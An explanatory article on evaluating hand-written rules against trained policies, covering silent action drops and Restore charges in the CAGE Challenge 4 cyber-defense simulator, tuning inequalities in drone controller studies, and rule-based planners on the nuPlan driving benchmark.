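Researchers usually compare new defenders with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which both have public code and trained weights. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes the method behind KEEP. KEEP treats the network as a graph, with machines as nodes and their connections as links. A neural network combines each machine's features with those of its neighbors and scores every possible action on every machine. The same weights apply to all machines, so the policy still works in episodes with more machines than those used in training. King and colleagues trained five such policies separately, one for each defending agent.

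*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) splits the defender's job between a top layer, which chooses the kind of response, and trained policies underneath, which choose the exact action and the machine. In H-MARL Expert, the top layer is a heuristic, a single hand-written rule that chooses to recover if a machine shows signs of compromise and to investigate otherwise.

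Singh and colleagues also trained a top layer to make the same choice. Over 100 episodes, it averaged −181.62, while the hand-written rule averaged −129.53. The rule did less well when they added a third option, blocking traffic between zones. Always blocking would have disrupted the employees too much, so the rule chose at random between investigating (75%) and blocking (25%). Training then became unstable, and the learned top layer did better. The hand-written layer worked well only when an expert knew the right choice and could state it in one line.

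### What happens when an agent is busy

TTCP's documentation tells agents to wait until an action is complete before launching another, but the simulator doesn't enforce this. At each step, it applies a test like this one to the action that an agent asserts:

```
if the agent has no action in progress:
    start the asserted action
```

If the agent is busy, the simulator discards the new action without queuing it or raising an error, because the code has no `else` branch for this case, and "Sleep" appears in the log. Rice and colleagues call this the silent drop.

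The simulator also subtracts one point for every Restore it receives from the evaluation code, including those it discards. TTCP's penalty tables don't list this charge, although Singh and colleagues mention that Restore is a costly action. A note in the simulator's code describes the charge as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime, but a discarded Restore causes no downtime.

Suppose an agent starts restoring machine A at step 10, and an alert about machine B arrives at step 11. A rule that keeps asking for a Restore of B until it starts would have this record:

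| Step | Asserted action | Result | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Restore A | The Restore starts | 1 |
| 11–14 | Restore B, four times | The simulator discards all four requests | 4 |
| 15 | Restore B | The Restore starts | 1 |

The agent restores two machines but is charged for six restores. If the rule had output the sleep action in steps 11 to 14, the agent would have restored the same machines at the same times and been charged for only two.

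To avoid this, a policy has to track whether its agent is busy. According to TTCP's documentation, the observation contains the mission phase, the firewall settings, the alerts and the messages from other agents, but no entry for an action in progress. A policy could infer this by counting steps since its last action. The simulator's raw output does include a busy flag, which KEEP and H-MARL Expert both read in their own wrappers. While an agent is busy, KEEP's wrapper sends Monitor, which carries no penalty, and H-MARL's allows only Sleep. The scripted attacker also checks its own busy flag. New defenders are therefore most at risk, such as a heuristic baseline written from the documentation.

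Access to the flag doesn't always prevent dropped actions. The language-model defender in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) receives the flag, but its prompt omits the Sleep action to keep it active. According to Rice and colleagues, 101 of the model's 499 recorded decisions in one episode shared the theme of requesting an Analyse while its DeployDecoy was still in progress. The simulator discards such requests because the agent is busy.

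Whether an action is penalized also depends on where the policy runs, because the simulator penalizes only the actions that outside code passes to it. A heuristic written as one of the simulator's built-in agents would receive no penalty for its Restores, while the same heuristic called from the evaluation loop, like a trained policy, would be penalized for each one. Running every policy through the same loop avoids at least this difference.

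Because each Restore costs exactly one point, Rice and colleagues could split the score difference between two runs into two parts. If *N* is the number of Restores a run sends and *L* is everything else it loses, then

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (*N*₂ − *N*₁) + (*L*₂ − *L*₁).

The first bracket is the difference in charges. The second covers disrupted services, lost work and the other penalties for what happened on the network.

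### Trained defenders without their busy checks

Rice and colleagues ran each released defender with its busy check on and then off to measure the check's effect. Both runs used the same 100 environment seeds, so they could be compared episode by episode.

| Defender | Check on | Check off | Points lost | Due to the charge | Due to everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 103.45 | −3.87 |
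| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 | 0.00 |

Without its check, KEEP did worse in 92 of the 100 episodes. It sent about 181 Restores per episode instead of 77, and the charge for the extra ones accounts for the whole loss. The 95% interval for the rest of the change in score runs from −19.5 to 10.6 points, so there is no sign that the network itself fared worse. Removing the check lowered the score by a similar amount, 82 to 155 points, against nine other attackers.

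The H-MARL result is even clearer. With the check off, the policy selected an action other than Sleep on almost every busy step, including 146 Restores per episode. The simulator discarded all of these selections, and the executed actions matched those of the original run at every step of all 100 episodes. The score still became more than twice as negative, falling to −282.41, and over half of that total was penalties for Restores that never ran.

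KEEP's two runs don't match action for action because KEEP makes extra random draws on busy steps when the check is off, and these shift its later draws.

H-MARL Expert leads KEEP by 50.89 points with both checks on, but by only 4.49 with both off. With the checks on, 40.3 of the 50.89 points come from charges, because KEEP restores 77 machines per episode and H-MARL Expert restores 37. Restoring less often may be a strength, but someone who sees only the two scores would probably assume that H-MARL Expert is much better at keeping the attacker out.

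These tests isolate the effect of the check on existing policies. They don't show how a policy would behave if it had trained without the check. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP to test that.

### A rule that can see the attacker

The charge can also make a good rule look very bad. Rice and colleagues placed KEEP under a supervising rule that has privileged information about which machines the attacker holds. If an agent's zone contains such a machine, the rule replaces KEEP's action with a Restore of that machine. Otherwise, KEEP acts as usual.

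They tested the rule in two versions. The firing version sends its Restore as soon as it finds a compromised machine, whether or not the agent is busy. In the waiting version, the evaluation code consults the rule only when the agent is idle. Both faced the standard attacker, and the table compares them with KEEP alone:

| Per episode | Firing | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the rule requests | 401.8 | 74.3 |
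| Extra Restore charges | 364.4 | 36.9 |
| Other losses avoided | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Score relative to KEEP | −332.97 | −5.5 |

The firing version beat KEEP in only 1 of 100 episodes. An evaluator with just this result would report that a trained policy with limited information had easily beaten a rule that knew the attacker's exact location. The waiting version scores about the same as KEEP. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −21.3 to 10.1, so the test doesn't show which scores higher.

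Yet both versions executed the same actions in all 100 episodes. The firing rule repeats each discarded request until the agent is free, as in the example with machines A and B. The 327-point difference between the versions therefore comes entirely from charges, and the comparison isolates the effect of how the evaluation code delivers the rule's requests.

Excluding the charges, the waiting rule outscored KEEP by 31.4 points (interval 16.4 to 46.2). It prevented more damage but needed more Restores, and the one-point charge for each Restore cancelled the benefit. Whether the rule is no better than KEEP therefore depends on whether that charge is right. The penalty tables already deduct points when employees can't use a machine during a Restore, so the charge, which is meant to represent that downtime, counts it a second time.

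### When a discarded action uses up the rule's turn

The firing rule could repeat its requests at every step, so dropped requests lowered its score but did not prevent any Restores. A human supervisor might click "restore", assume that it worked and move on. Rice and colleagues approximated this by making the rule wait at least 32 steps between interventions for the same agent. With this limit, a dropped Restore still counts as an intervention, so the machine may stay compromised for a long time before the rule can try again.

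With this slower rule, firing averaged 12.8 points lower than no supervision on KEEP and 24.3 lower on H-MARL Expert. Waiting averaged 12.5 and 3.3 points higher than no supervision, but the evidence that either gain is real is weak. The advantage of waiting over firing is much clearer, at 25.3 and 27.6 points. On KEEP, about half of that advantage comes from the difference in charges and the other half from less damage. On H-MARL Expert, most of it comes from the difference in charges.

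The proportions change when missed Restores do more harm. Against a second attacker, which Rice and colleagues designed to focus on disrupting services, waiting improved the score by 172.7 points on KEEP and 316.3 on H-MARL Expert. The charge accounted for only 11.8 and 20.9 of those points. The rest came from the Restores that never ran and from the rule not responding after each one.

In these experiments, dropped requests made H-MARL Expert look harder to supervise than KEEP. Rice and colleagues measured how much of the gap between each defender and their true-state reference policy the supervisor could close. When firing, it closed 54% for KEEP and 17% for H-MARL Expert. Before noticing the drops, the researchers took this difference as a sign that H-MARL's layered design was harder to supervise. But H-MARL's agents were busy 52.9% of the time and KEEP's 38.5%, so the simulator discarded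 more of the requests to H-MARL. When the supervisor waited, it closed 74% of the gap for KEEP and 73% for H-MARL Expert.

An experiment on timing had a similar problem. One rule had a budget of 77 Restores for KEEP's agents, requested them as fast as it could, and scored −874. Another left 32 steps between its Restores and scored −680. But on average only 14.6 of the fast rule's 77 requests ran, so the result gave no reason to prefer the slower schedule. When the rules waited for idle agents, the fast one scored −328 and the slower one −490. These scores don't exactly reverse the first comparison, because a rule that has to wait can no longer act in a burst.

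The evaluation code can also avoid drops by storing a request made while the agent is busy and delivering it once the agent is free. Against the service-disrupting attacker, KEEP did about as well with stored requests as with waiting. H-MARL Expert scored 29.9 points lower with stored requests than with waiting, perhaps because a stored request is based on the situation a few steps earlier.

### Two hand-written defenders

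The drops also distorted a comparison between two heuristics. One analyzes a machine after its first alert, then restores it after a second alert or a confirmed malicious file. The other responds to alerts in much the same way but uses its spare steps to set up decoys, up to three per machine. Each replaced the trained defender and ran under the supervising rule with its 32-step gap, against the service-disrupting attacker.

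| Delivery | Without decoys | With decoys | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | −949.63 | −1,193.23 | 243.6 |
| Waiting | −372.64 | −413.37 | 40.7 |

The first row is weaker evidence that decoys do harm than it appears, because the simulator discarded more Restores when the defender used decoys. A decoy takes two steps to set up, so the agents that used decoys were busy 31.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the others. The supervisor requested 58.9 Restores for the defender with decoys, of which 26.4 ran, and 55.9 for the defender without, of which 39.3 ran. The simulator also discarded many of the defenders' own actions. The decoy defender requested 772.5 decoys per episode and set up 203.7, but its memory listed the discarded ones as done.

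Both heuristics had the same interface and the same fault, but the fault affected their scores differently. It penalizes a policy for keeping its agents busy, and one heuristic kept its agents busier than the other.

Waiting fixes several problems at once, including the supervisor's lost Restores, its silence after each one, the defenders' own lost actions and the charges, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Rice and colleagues do estimate that charges for the decoy defender's own extra Restores explain roughly 30% of the original gap. It is also uncertain whether the remaining 40.7 points are a real effect of decoys. The 95% interval, from 13.2 to 68.6, excludes zero, but the decoy defender still won 41 of the 100 episodes, which is compatible with chance. A third heuristic, which sets up one decoy on every server, was only 7.9 points behind the version without decoys,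 which could easily be noise.

### The maintainers' position and the proposed repairs

CAGE Challenge 4's maintainers say that the simulator is meant to discard these actions. The challenge lead told a user in April 2024 that it ignores additional actions while a defending agent is executing one. After a separate report about inconsistent Restore costs, the maintainers wrote that they would probably leave the code alone and update the documentation, because changing the code would make it impossible to compare agents after the competition.

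Both positions are reasonable, since a technician who is reinstalling one machine can't start on another, and new scoring would make later results hard to compare with earlier ones. Rice and colleagues agree that the design is sound, but they object that the agent gets no error, that the documented observation doesn't include the busy state, and that the team loses points for work that nobody did.

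Rice and colleagues propose that the simulator either reject a busy agent's action with an explicit error or stop asking busy agents for actions. They would also make the busy flag part of the documented observation, list the Restore penalty in the penalty tables, and apply it only to accepted Restores. The last change is necessary even with an explicit error, because the simulator currently gives an invalid action the same penalty as the action requested. They also want the evaluation log to include the reward and the true state at each step. The log currently contains only executed actions, observations, and a total for the episode, so readers cannot use it to identify discarded requests or their penalties.

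Earlier versions of the simulator had other faults. *CybORG++* (2024) reported that several defensive actions in CAGE Challenge 2 didn't work as intended and that the defender's observations sometimes missed an attack. The simulator couldn't silently drop actions there, because every action took one step.

Rice and colleagues studied one simulator and two learned defenders. They make no claims about simulators with a different controller, and they didn't test an agent built only on the documented observation. The losses of 99.58 and 145.98 points therefore apply to two particular policies with their checks removed. A new policy's loss would depend on how often it selects Restore actions while busy.

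An evaluator doesn't have to wait for the repairs, because the wrapper can do the waiting:

```
def act(observation):
    rule.remember(observation)
    if agent_is_busy():
        return SLEEP
    return rule.choose()
```

The busy test can read the simulator's flag or count steps using the table of action durations. The flag is hardly privileged information, since a real response tool could detect when its reinstallation had finished. The first line of the function must run even when the agent is busy, because the simulator reports each alert only once. A wrapper that skipped this line would lose every alert that arrived during a five-step Restore. Singh and colleagues found that remembering past alerts improved a trained defender's reward by 12%.

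Simple arithmetic can sometimes show what published numbers include. An action that takes *d* steps keeps an agent busy for *d* − 1 further steps, which the simulator's log records as Sleep. Rice and colleagues used this to check HC-MARL, a defender that Qu and colleagues published in 2026. Its action counts imply 2,257 busy steps per episode, and the published table lists 2,265 Sleeps, so the table probably counts executed actions. The table also lists about 232 Restores per episode. At one point each, the penalties for these would exceed the 146.2 points that HC-MARL supposedly loses in total. Either the published score leaves out these penalties, or the runs behind it used far fewer Restores than the table shows.

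## Giving both sides the same information and tuning

A comparison between a braking rule and a neural network can be unfair even when both run through the same wrapper and every action arrives on time. The network may observe something the rule doesn't, such as the truck's acceleration. It may have trained on the score used to rank the two policies, while the engineer designed the rule to give passengers a smooth ride. It may have trained on the wet roads that appear in the test, while the engineer chose the rule's safety margin on dry ones. The network's developers may also have spent a month on it, compared with the afternoon the engineer spent on the rule.

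The rule-based system and the trained policy can differ in observations, objective, tuning cases and tuning effort, so an evaluator has to check all four. Giving the rule the truck's acceleration doesn't help much if its margin is still tuned for different roads from the ones in the test.

### When privileged information is legitimate

An observation is fair input if the policy could also have it in deployment. A drone flying a planned route has the route on board, so its policy can take the next few waypoints as input. A network defender has no list of the machines an intruder controls, so a policy that reads one from the simulator can serve only as a reference and should be labeled as one.

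*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes several trained defenders that the team entered in CAGE Challenge 2, a predecessor of CAGE Challenge 4. The team also trained a reference policy, "Full Visibility", which received no false alerts, missed no real ones and knew which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73, where zero is perfect. The team's best entry, which combined the votes of 37 networks, scored −57.14 and came second. The results table lists Full Visibility in a separate last row, without a competition place.

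Wolk and colleagues took the small gap of 2.4 points as a sign that their entries were good. But the reference used mostly default training settings, whereas the entries came from searches over settings and attacker mixes, so the gap could understate how much a defender would gain from better information. Against an attacker that follows a fixed path, their two voting defenders beat the reference. Wolk and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's predictability, which makes clean alerts less valuable, but the unequal tuning may also have contributed.

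Privileged information is also acceptable during training if the finished policy doesn't need it. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trained defenders for CAGE Challenge 4 with a "centralized critic", a second network that estimates how well the team is doing. The critic receives all five agents' observations during training, but each agent later acts only on its own. For a fair comparison, whoever writes the competing rule should be able to replay practice episodes with all five agents' observations visible.

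### A drone controller with and without its handicaps

The most careful test of these inequalities comes from drone control. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) surveyed twelve earlier papers on making quadrotors (drones with four rotors) follow a path. Only four compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a hand-designed controller. In all four, the researchers optimized the learned policy for an explicit objective but did not do the same for the controller. None of them tuned the controller on moving paths, and some took it from the firmware of a commercial drone.

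The survey's table also shows that the other inequalities were less common. In three of the four papers, the learned policy was trained without path data or information about the path ahead, and the controller had neither. In the fourth, on a method called DATT, the learned policy had both advantages over the controller.

Kunapuli and colleagues then ran their own comparison in simulation. Their hand-designed policy was a geometric controller, which works in two stages. The first stage computes the acceleration that the drone needs:

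*a* = −*K*ₚ(*p* − *p*_d) − *K*ᵥ(*v* − *v*_d) + *a*_d + a correction for gravity

Here *p* and *v* are the drone's position and velocity, *p*_d and *v*_d are their target values on the path, and *K*ₚ and *K*ᵥ are gains, which set how strongly the controller responds to each error. The second stage turns the drone to the orientation that produces this acceleration, using two more gains. Separate gains for each of the three axes would make twelve, but Kunapuli and colleagues used the same gains for pitch and roll, which left eight.

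The term *a*_d is the acceleration of the path itself. It is called feedforward because it lets the drone start turning before it drifts off course. Without it, the controller can only react to errors after they appear.

To give both sides the same objective, Kunapuli and colleagues tuned the controller's eight gains on the reward they used to train the neural network. The reward gives up to 15 points for being in the right place and subtracts points for errors in heading, velocity and rotation. They tuned with Optuna, a search program that uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings. They tuned the controller and trained the network on the same family of random looping paths, with the same random starting errors. Both also received the next ten waypoints, each a position and a heading. The network took these directly as input, and the controller used them to estimate *a*_d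 and the other derivatives it needs.

They also put the handicaps back one at a time, on a drone with a rigid arm whose tip had to follow the path:

| Version of the geometric controller | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tuned on the reward and on moving paths, with waypoints | 13.792 |
| Gains tuned for hovering instead | 13.695 |
| Gains set by hand | 13.494 |
| No waypoints | 11.937 |
| An integral term (accumulated past error) instead of waypoints | 11.524 |

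The learned policy scored 13.621 with waypoints and 11.559 without. A study that gave the learned policy waypoints and the controller only an integral term would report the learned policy ahead by 2.1 points. When both have waypoints, the controller is ahead by 0.17 points. Withholding the waypoints lowered the controller's score about six times as much as setting its gains by hand did, although someone less skilled might have set gains that lowered it more.

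### Results on equal terms

Kunapuli and colleagues ran the best version of each policy 1,000 times on two vehicles:

| Vehicle | Policy | Reward | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain drone | Learned | 14.196 ± 0.48 | 0.119 m | 0.274 rad |
| Plain drone | Geometric controller | 13.447 ± 1.61 | 0.158 m | 0.483 rad |
| Drone with arm | Learned | 13.621 ± 1.28 | 0.118 m | 0.487 rad |
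| Drone with arm | Geometric controller | 13.792 ± 1.28 | 0.136 m | 0.405 rad |

Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller beats reinforcement learning on reward, but their table supports this only for the drone with an arm. On the plain drone, the learned policy does better on all three measures.

Each run starts with the drone off its path, so the averages also combine the error while it returns with the error afterward. The learned policy returns faster but then keeps a small constant offset, while the controller takes longer but its error then shrinks to zero. Longer flights therefore favor the controller, so the choice of episode length affects the ranking.

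The learned policy's speed matters most when there is little time. In one test, the drone with an arm had to catch a thrown ball. With two seconds to reach it, the learned policy caught 99% of the balls and the controller caught 97%. With 1.09 seconds, the learned policy caught 100% and the controller 37%. With 0.79 seconds, the learned policy caught 65% and the controller 30%.

This test was also unequal, because the learned policy observed the tip of the arm while the controller used the drone's center of mass. Kunapuli and colleagues therefore trained another network that observed only the center of mass. It caught 75% of the balls with 1.09 seconds available and 72% with 0.79. At 1.09 seconds, the better observation accounts for 25 of the 63 percentage points between the original learned policy and the controller. The other 38 are the gap between the controller and a network with the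 same observations. Training a second network on the controller's observations is an easy way to separate the value of a sensor from the value of learning, and it would work in most comparisons of this kind.

The learned policy also performed better on unfamiliar vehicles. When the plain drone's mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio varied at random within a 20% range, the learned policy scored 13.558 and the controller 12.162, after both were optimized on drones that varied in the same way. Kunapuli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning when the real vehicle's properties are uncertain. But versions optimized on only one vehicle scored 13.345 and 12.005 in the same test, so varying the drones during optimization added little to either score or to the learned policy's lead.

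The result reverses when the simulation models the motors inaccurately. In the simplest simulation, motors deliver any force immediately, while in a more realistic one they take time to speed up and have a maximum output. When both sides were optimized in the simple simulation and tested in the realistic one, the learned policy scored 2.941 and the controller scored 12.709. Kunapuli and colleagues think the learned policy had learned to jump between extreme commands, which slower motors can't follow. When both sides were optimized in the realistic simulation, the learned policy led again, by 13.053 to 12.595.

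The simulator is thus one of the tuning cases, and an evaluator who trains and tests a learned policy in the same simulator gives it a perfect model of the test. The last pair of scores is relevant to teams with an accurate motor model, and the first pair to teams without one.

Some inequalities remained. The reward follows earlier work on learned policies by some of the same researchers, so it may suit training better than the controller. Effort is also hard to compare, because training the network took 200 million simulated steps, about half an hour on one graphics processor, but the paper doesn't report how many gain settings Optuna tried. Kunapuli and colleagues did not rerun the earlier studies, so their results show that the handicaps can reverse a ranking but don't show whether they did so in any particular paper.

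### What "heuristic" can mean

The geometric controller draws on decades of control theory. In cyber defense, researchers use "heuristic" for both carefully engineered systems and rules someone could write in ten minutes.

CAGE Challenge 2 came with four baselines. The heuristic one had a single response, Restore. The trained one used PPO and could also analyze machines, remove malicious files and set up decoys. The total score adds up the average results against the different attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Wolk and colleagues reproduce the organizers' figures:

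| Defender | Total score | 30-step game against a slow, exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO | −95.47 | −7.31 |
| Restore only | −823.89 | −44.29 |
| Random | −2,015.61 | −33.43 |
| Doing nothing | −3,112.2 | −39.31 |

The trained defender clearly beats the Restore-only rule. The rule avoids about three-quarters of the loss from doing nothing, but it does worse than doing nothing in the short game against the exploring attacker. The rule is a weak baseline, so the table shows that PPO beats one simple rule but gives little evidence of how well an expert-written rule would perform.

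The scores of learned policies also vary with effort. Wolk and colleagues' own entries all build on PPO, and their totals range from −120.15 to −57.14. The worst scored below the organizers' PPO baseline, and Wolk and colleagues say a more thorough search over that entry's settings might have improved it.

Engineered heuristics won CAGE Challenge 4. The winning heuristic scored −113.81, and the second-place entry scored −118.46. KEEP, the best trained entry, came fifth of 14 with −193.68. The organizers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, had designed the challenge specifically to test multi-agent reinforcement learning (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*).

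Later work has narrowed the gap. H-MARL Expert, released after the competition, would have placed third with a score of −129.53, though its top layer is a hand-written rule. Rice and colleagues point out that none of the four entries above KEEP released code, so the strongest known heuristics are missing from most comparisons.

Silva's study includes a much simpler rule for the same simulator. It monitors by default, restores a machine when an alert reports a malicious process, and blocks traffic when network alerts persist. Silva says the rule does not reproduce the winning heuristic, but the results table lists it as "Rule-based" and cites the organizers' paper, so a reader who skips the text could easily confuse the two.

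| Policy in Silva's study | Average score | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | −8,124 | 115.9 |
| Doing nothing | −6,792 | 0 |
| Random | −5,149 | 426.1 |
| Best trained policy (by score) | −3,937 | 316.2 |

The simple rule did worse than taking no action. According to Silva, this is because the accumulated cost of its extra Restores "overwhelms the security benefit". The study counts an episode as a violation if the defenders use more than 50 Restores, and the rule uses more than 100.

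The figures in the table contradict this. The random policy requested almost four times as many Restores and scored about 3,000 points better. Silva added the limit of 50, which is counted separately from the simulator's score. The simulator deducts one point per Restore, so the rule lost about 116 points for its Restores, less than a tenth of the 1,332-point difference between it and doing nothing.

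Blocked traffic is a more likely cause. As Silva describes it, the rule closes connections between parts of the network and never reopens them, which would stop employees from working for the rest of the episode. A random policy also reopens connections. The results table has no column for blocks, so this is a guess, but running the rule with blocking switched off would show whether it is right.

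Silva attributes the winning heuristics' success to filtering events, avoiding invalid actions, changing the traffic rules with the mission phase and restoring machines selectively, none of which this rule does. According to Rice and colleagues, the first-placed team's system also kept a record of each machine's alerts until it had cleaned or restored that machine.

According to King and colleagues, the organizers instead attributed the ranking to the trained entries, most of which could not adapt to networks that change from one episode to the next. A rule such as "restore the machine with the alert" works on a network of any size, but a neural network with a fixed input for each machine has to learn what to do when the machines move. KEEP's place in the ranking fits this explanation, since it applies the same weights to every machine.

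Silva compared an unrefined rule with networks that had barely started to learn. The networks trained for 200 episodes, whereas improvement stops at around 50,000, according to a comment in KEEP's training code. In Silva's table, a trained policy beats a heuristic by more than 4,000 points, while in the competition a heuristic beat the best trained entry by 80.

The rule and the trained policy also had different objectives. Silva reports that the simple rule broke the 50-Restore limit in every episode, while a policy trained with the limit broke it in only 0.3% of episodes. But that policy also had a hard guard that refused further Restores once the allowance ran out. The rule had neither this guard nor any other mechanism for keeping to the limit. A counter that stops the rule at 50 Restores takes a few lines of code and would presumably have removed nearly all of its violations.

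### Matching the tuning budgets

Effort is the hardest of the four to equalize, partly because people also do a lot of design work on trained agents. A comparison that counts human hours only for the rule leaves out that work. HC-MARL, another trained defender for CAGE Challenge 4, uses a hand-designed mask that limits its choices according to signs of compromise. Rice and colleagues note that it scores −146.2 with the mask and −388.5 without it, so its lead over earlier trained defenders comes entirely from the mask. In the AICA Challenge, another competition for cyber-defense agents, only one machine-learning entry came close to the organizers' heuristic. According to the challenge's *Results*, that entry was built on top of the heuristic and reused its code for exploring the network.

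A workable procedure for matching budgets has seven steps:

1. Before any tuning, write down what each policy observes, which actions it may take and which score decides the comparison. Divide the test conditions into three sets, one for tuning, one for choosing between versions and one for the final test.
2. Turn the rule's constants into parameters and let a search program tune them on the same score and the same cases as the learned policy. The braking rule has three: the assumed deceleration, the delay and the safety margin.
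3. Set the same maximum number of simulated steps for both sides, and let either side stop early once it no longer improves. A search over eight gains will usually level off long before a network with 275,717 parameters, the size of the one that Kunapuli and colleagues trained.
4. Record the hours people spend on each side. For the learned policy, these include designing the reward, encoding the inputs, building masks, choosing training settings and investigating failed runs.
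5. Count every look at the set for choosing between versions. An engineer who watches the rule fail there and then edits it has used one trial, as has a researcher who discards a training run because of its score there.
6. Save a version of each policy at regular intervals, and plot its score against both the hours and the simulated steps spent so far.
7. Freeze both policies and run the final test once.

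The fifth step matters because people can overfit too. If an engineer adds an exception to the rule for each crash in the test episodes, the rule will do well on those episodes because it was fitted to them, just as a network trained on them would.

One objection is that hand design and training can't be measured in one unit. Any claim that their budgets are equal would depend on an arbitrary rate for converting engineering hours into processor hours.

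Hours of work and hours of computing have no natural exchange rate, but many comparisons don't need one. Suppose the braking rule took 60 hours of work, while the network took 30 hours of work and 400 hours of computing, and the rule scores higher. The evaluator can then give the network's developers more of both until the network's score stops improving. If the rule still leads, unequal effort is no longer a good explanation for the gap. When the network leads, the evaluator can apply the same test to the rule, which would have exposed the weakness of Silva's simple rule within a day or two.

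An exchange rate between human work and computing matters only when extra effort changes the winner. If the network overtakes the rule after 1,000 hours of computing, the result to report is that threshold. People choosing between the two can then apply their local prices. At $100 for an hour of work and $3 for an hour of computing, the rule cost $6,000, as did the network by the time it caught up.

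Prices don't solve every problem. An expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner, so it's best to have two or three people write rules independently and to report all of their scores, just as careful researchers train a network several times and report every run. Much of the work on both sides also happened long before the project, in control theory for the rules and in reinforcement learning libraries for the trained policies. Both sides can use that work for free, so it makes sense to count only the hours spent on the task at hand.

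## When the heuristic shares the benchmark's own rules: driving planners

A rule can start with an advantage that isn't counted in its tuning budget. Its designers may have copied the benchmark's scoring formula into it, or the benchmark may use a version of the same rule to drive the surrounding traffic. Both are true of a well-known comparison between rules and trained networks on the driving benchmark nuPlan. The policies compared are planners, which output a path for the next few seconds and leave the steering and braking to a separate controller.

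### Three ways to score a planner

nuPlan takes its scenarios from 1,300 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map, a route and the exact positions of the road users around it, and returns a path for the next eight seconds.

In open-loop evaluation, the simulator replays the recording and compares the planner's path with what the human driver did next, without letting the planner move the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives the car, so a small error can put the car somewhere the human driver never was, and the planner has to recover from there. Background traffic in closed loop can be non-reactive or reactive. Non-reactive traffic repeats the recording, even if that means driving into the planner's car. Reactive traffic follows a simple driving rule and brakes for a car ahead.

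Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the closed-loop formula:

score = multipliers × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Each part is between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. A multiplier drops to 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle or a person, leaves the road, drives more than six meters against the traffic or covers less than a fifth of the human driver's distance. Hitting a traffic cone halves the score. A planner that drives safely and legally, covers 90% of the human's distance and brakes too hard for comfort gets (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 0)/16, or 84 points. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, these metrics reward conservative driving.

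### An old driver model against trained planners

The rule behind the reactive traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which dates from 2000. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead:

d*v*/d*t* = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)ᵟ − (*s*_d/*s*)²]

*s*_d = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*))

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed it aims for (usually the speed limit), *s* the gap to the car ahead and Δ*v* the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap *s*_d is the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀, the distance the car covers in a time *T*, and an allowance for closing speed. The constants *a* and *b* are the maximum acceleration and deceleration, and the exponent δ sets how abruptly the car stops accelerating as it nears its target speed. Dauner and colleagues used *s*₀ = 1 m, *T* = 1.5 s, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 3 m/s² and δ = 4.

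Suppose a car is doing 10 m/s where the limit is 15 m/s, 30 meters behind a car doing 8 m/s. The following car's desired gap is 1 + 15 + 20/(2√3), or about 21.8 meters. Its acceleration is 1 − (10/15)⁴ − (21.8/30)², or about 0.3 m/s², so it speeds up a little. At a gap of 20 meters, its acceleration is about −0.4 m/s², so it brakes gently.

The formula only controls speed. The car steers by following the center of its lane, and a search through the map picks the lanes. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used this planner as one of the baselines in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, running it on a set of 1,118 scenarios they named Val14.

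| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rule | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Trained | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | Trained | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| Urban Driver | Trained | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Trained | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Mixed | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Replay of the human driver | – | 80 | 94 | 100 |

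IDM beat the best trained planner, PlanCNN, in both kinds of closed-loop traffic. In open-loop tests the order nearly reversed, and IDM came last. The open-loop winner, PDM-Open, is a small network whose only inputs are the center of the lane and the car's own recent motion. It scored 86 even though it can't detect a stopped truck, which is a good reason not to use open-loop results as evidence of safety.

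Dauner and colleagues also show that changing a single rule-based planner can move its open-loop and closed-loop scores in opposite directions. When they cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its reactive closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54. In one of their examples, IDM picks a different lane from the human driver, which lowers its open-loop score but does no harm on the road. PDM-Open picks the human's lane but accumulates small errors until it leaves the road.

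### PDM-Closed

IDM needs a single target speed, and Dauner and colleagues found that any one value made the car either too aggressive in some scenarios or too slow in others. Their stronger rule, PDM-Closed, tries several speeds and keeps the best result:

1. It finds the center of the lanes along the route.
2. It forecasts the traffic by assuming that everyone keeps their current speed and direction.
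3. It runs IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the limit, along three lines: the lane center, one meter to its left and one meter to its right. This gives 15 proposals, each four seconds long.
4. It simulates how the car would actually follow each proposal, using a copy of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model.
5. It scores each simulated drive for collisions, leaving the road, driving against the traffic, progress, time to collision and comfort.
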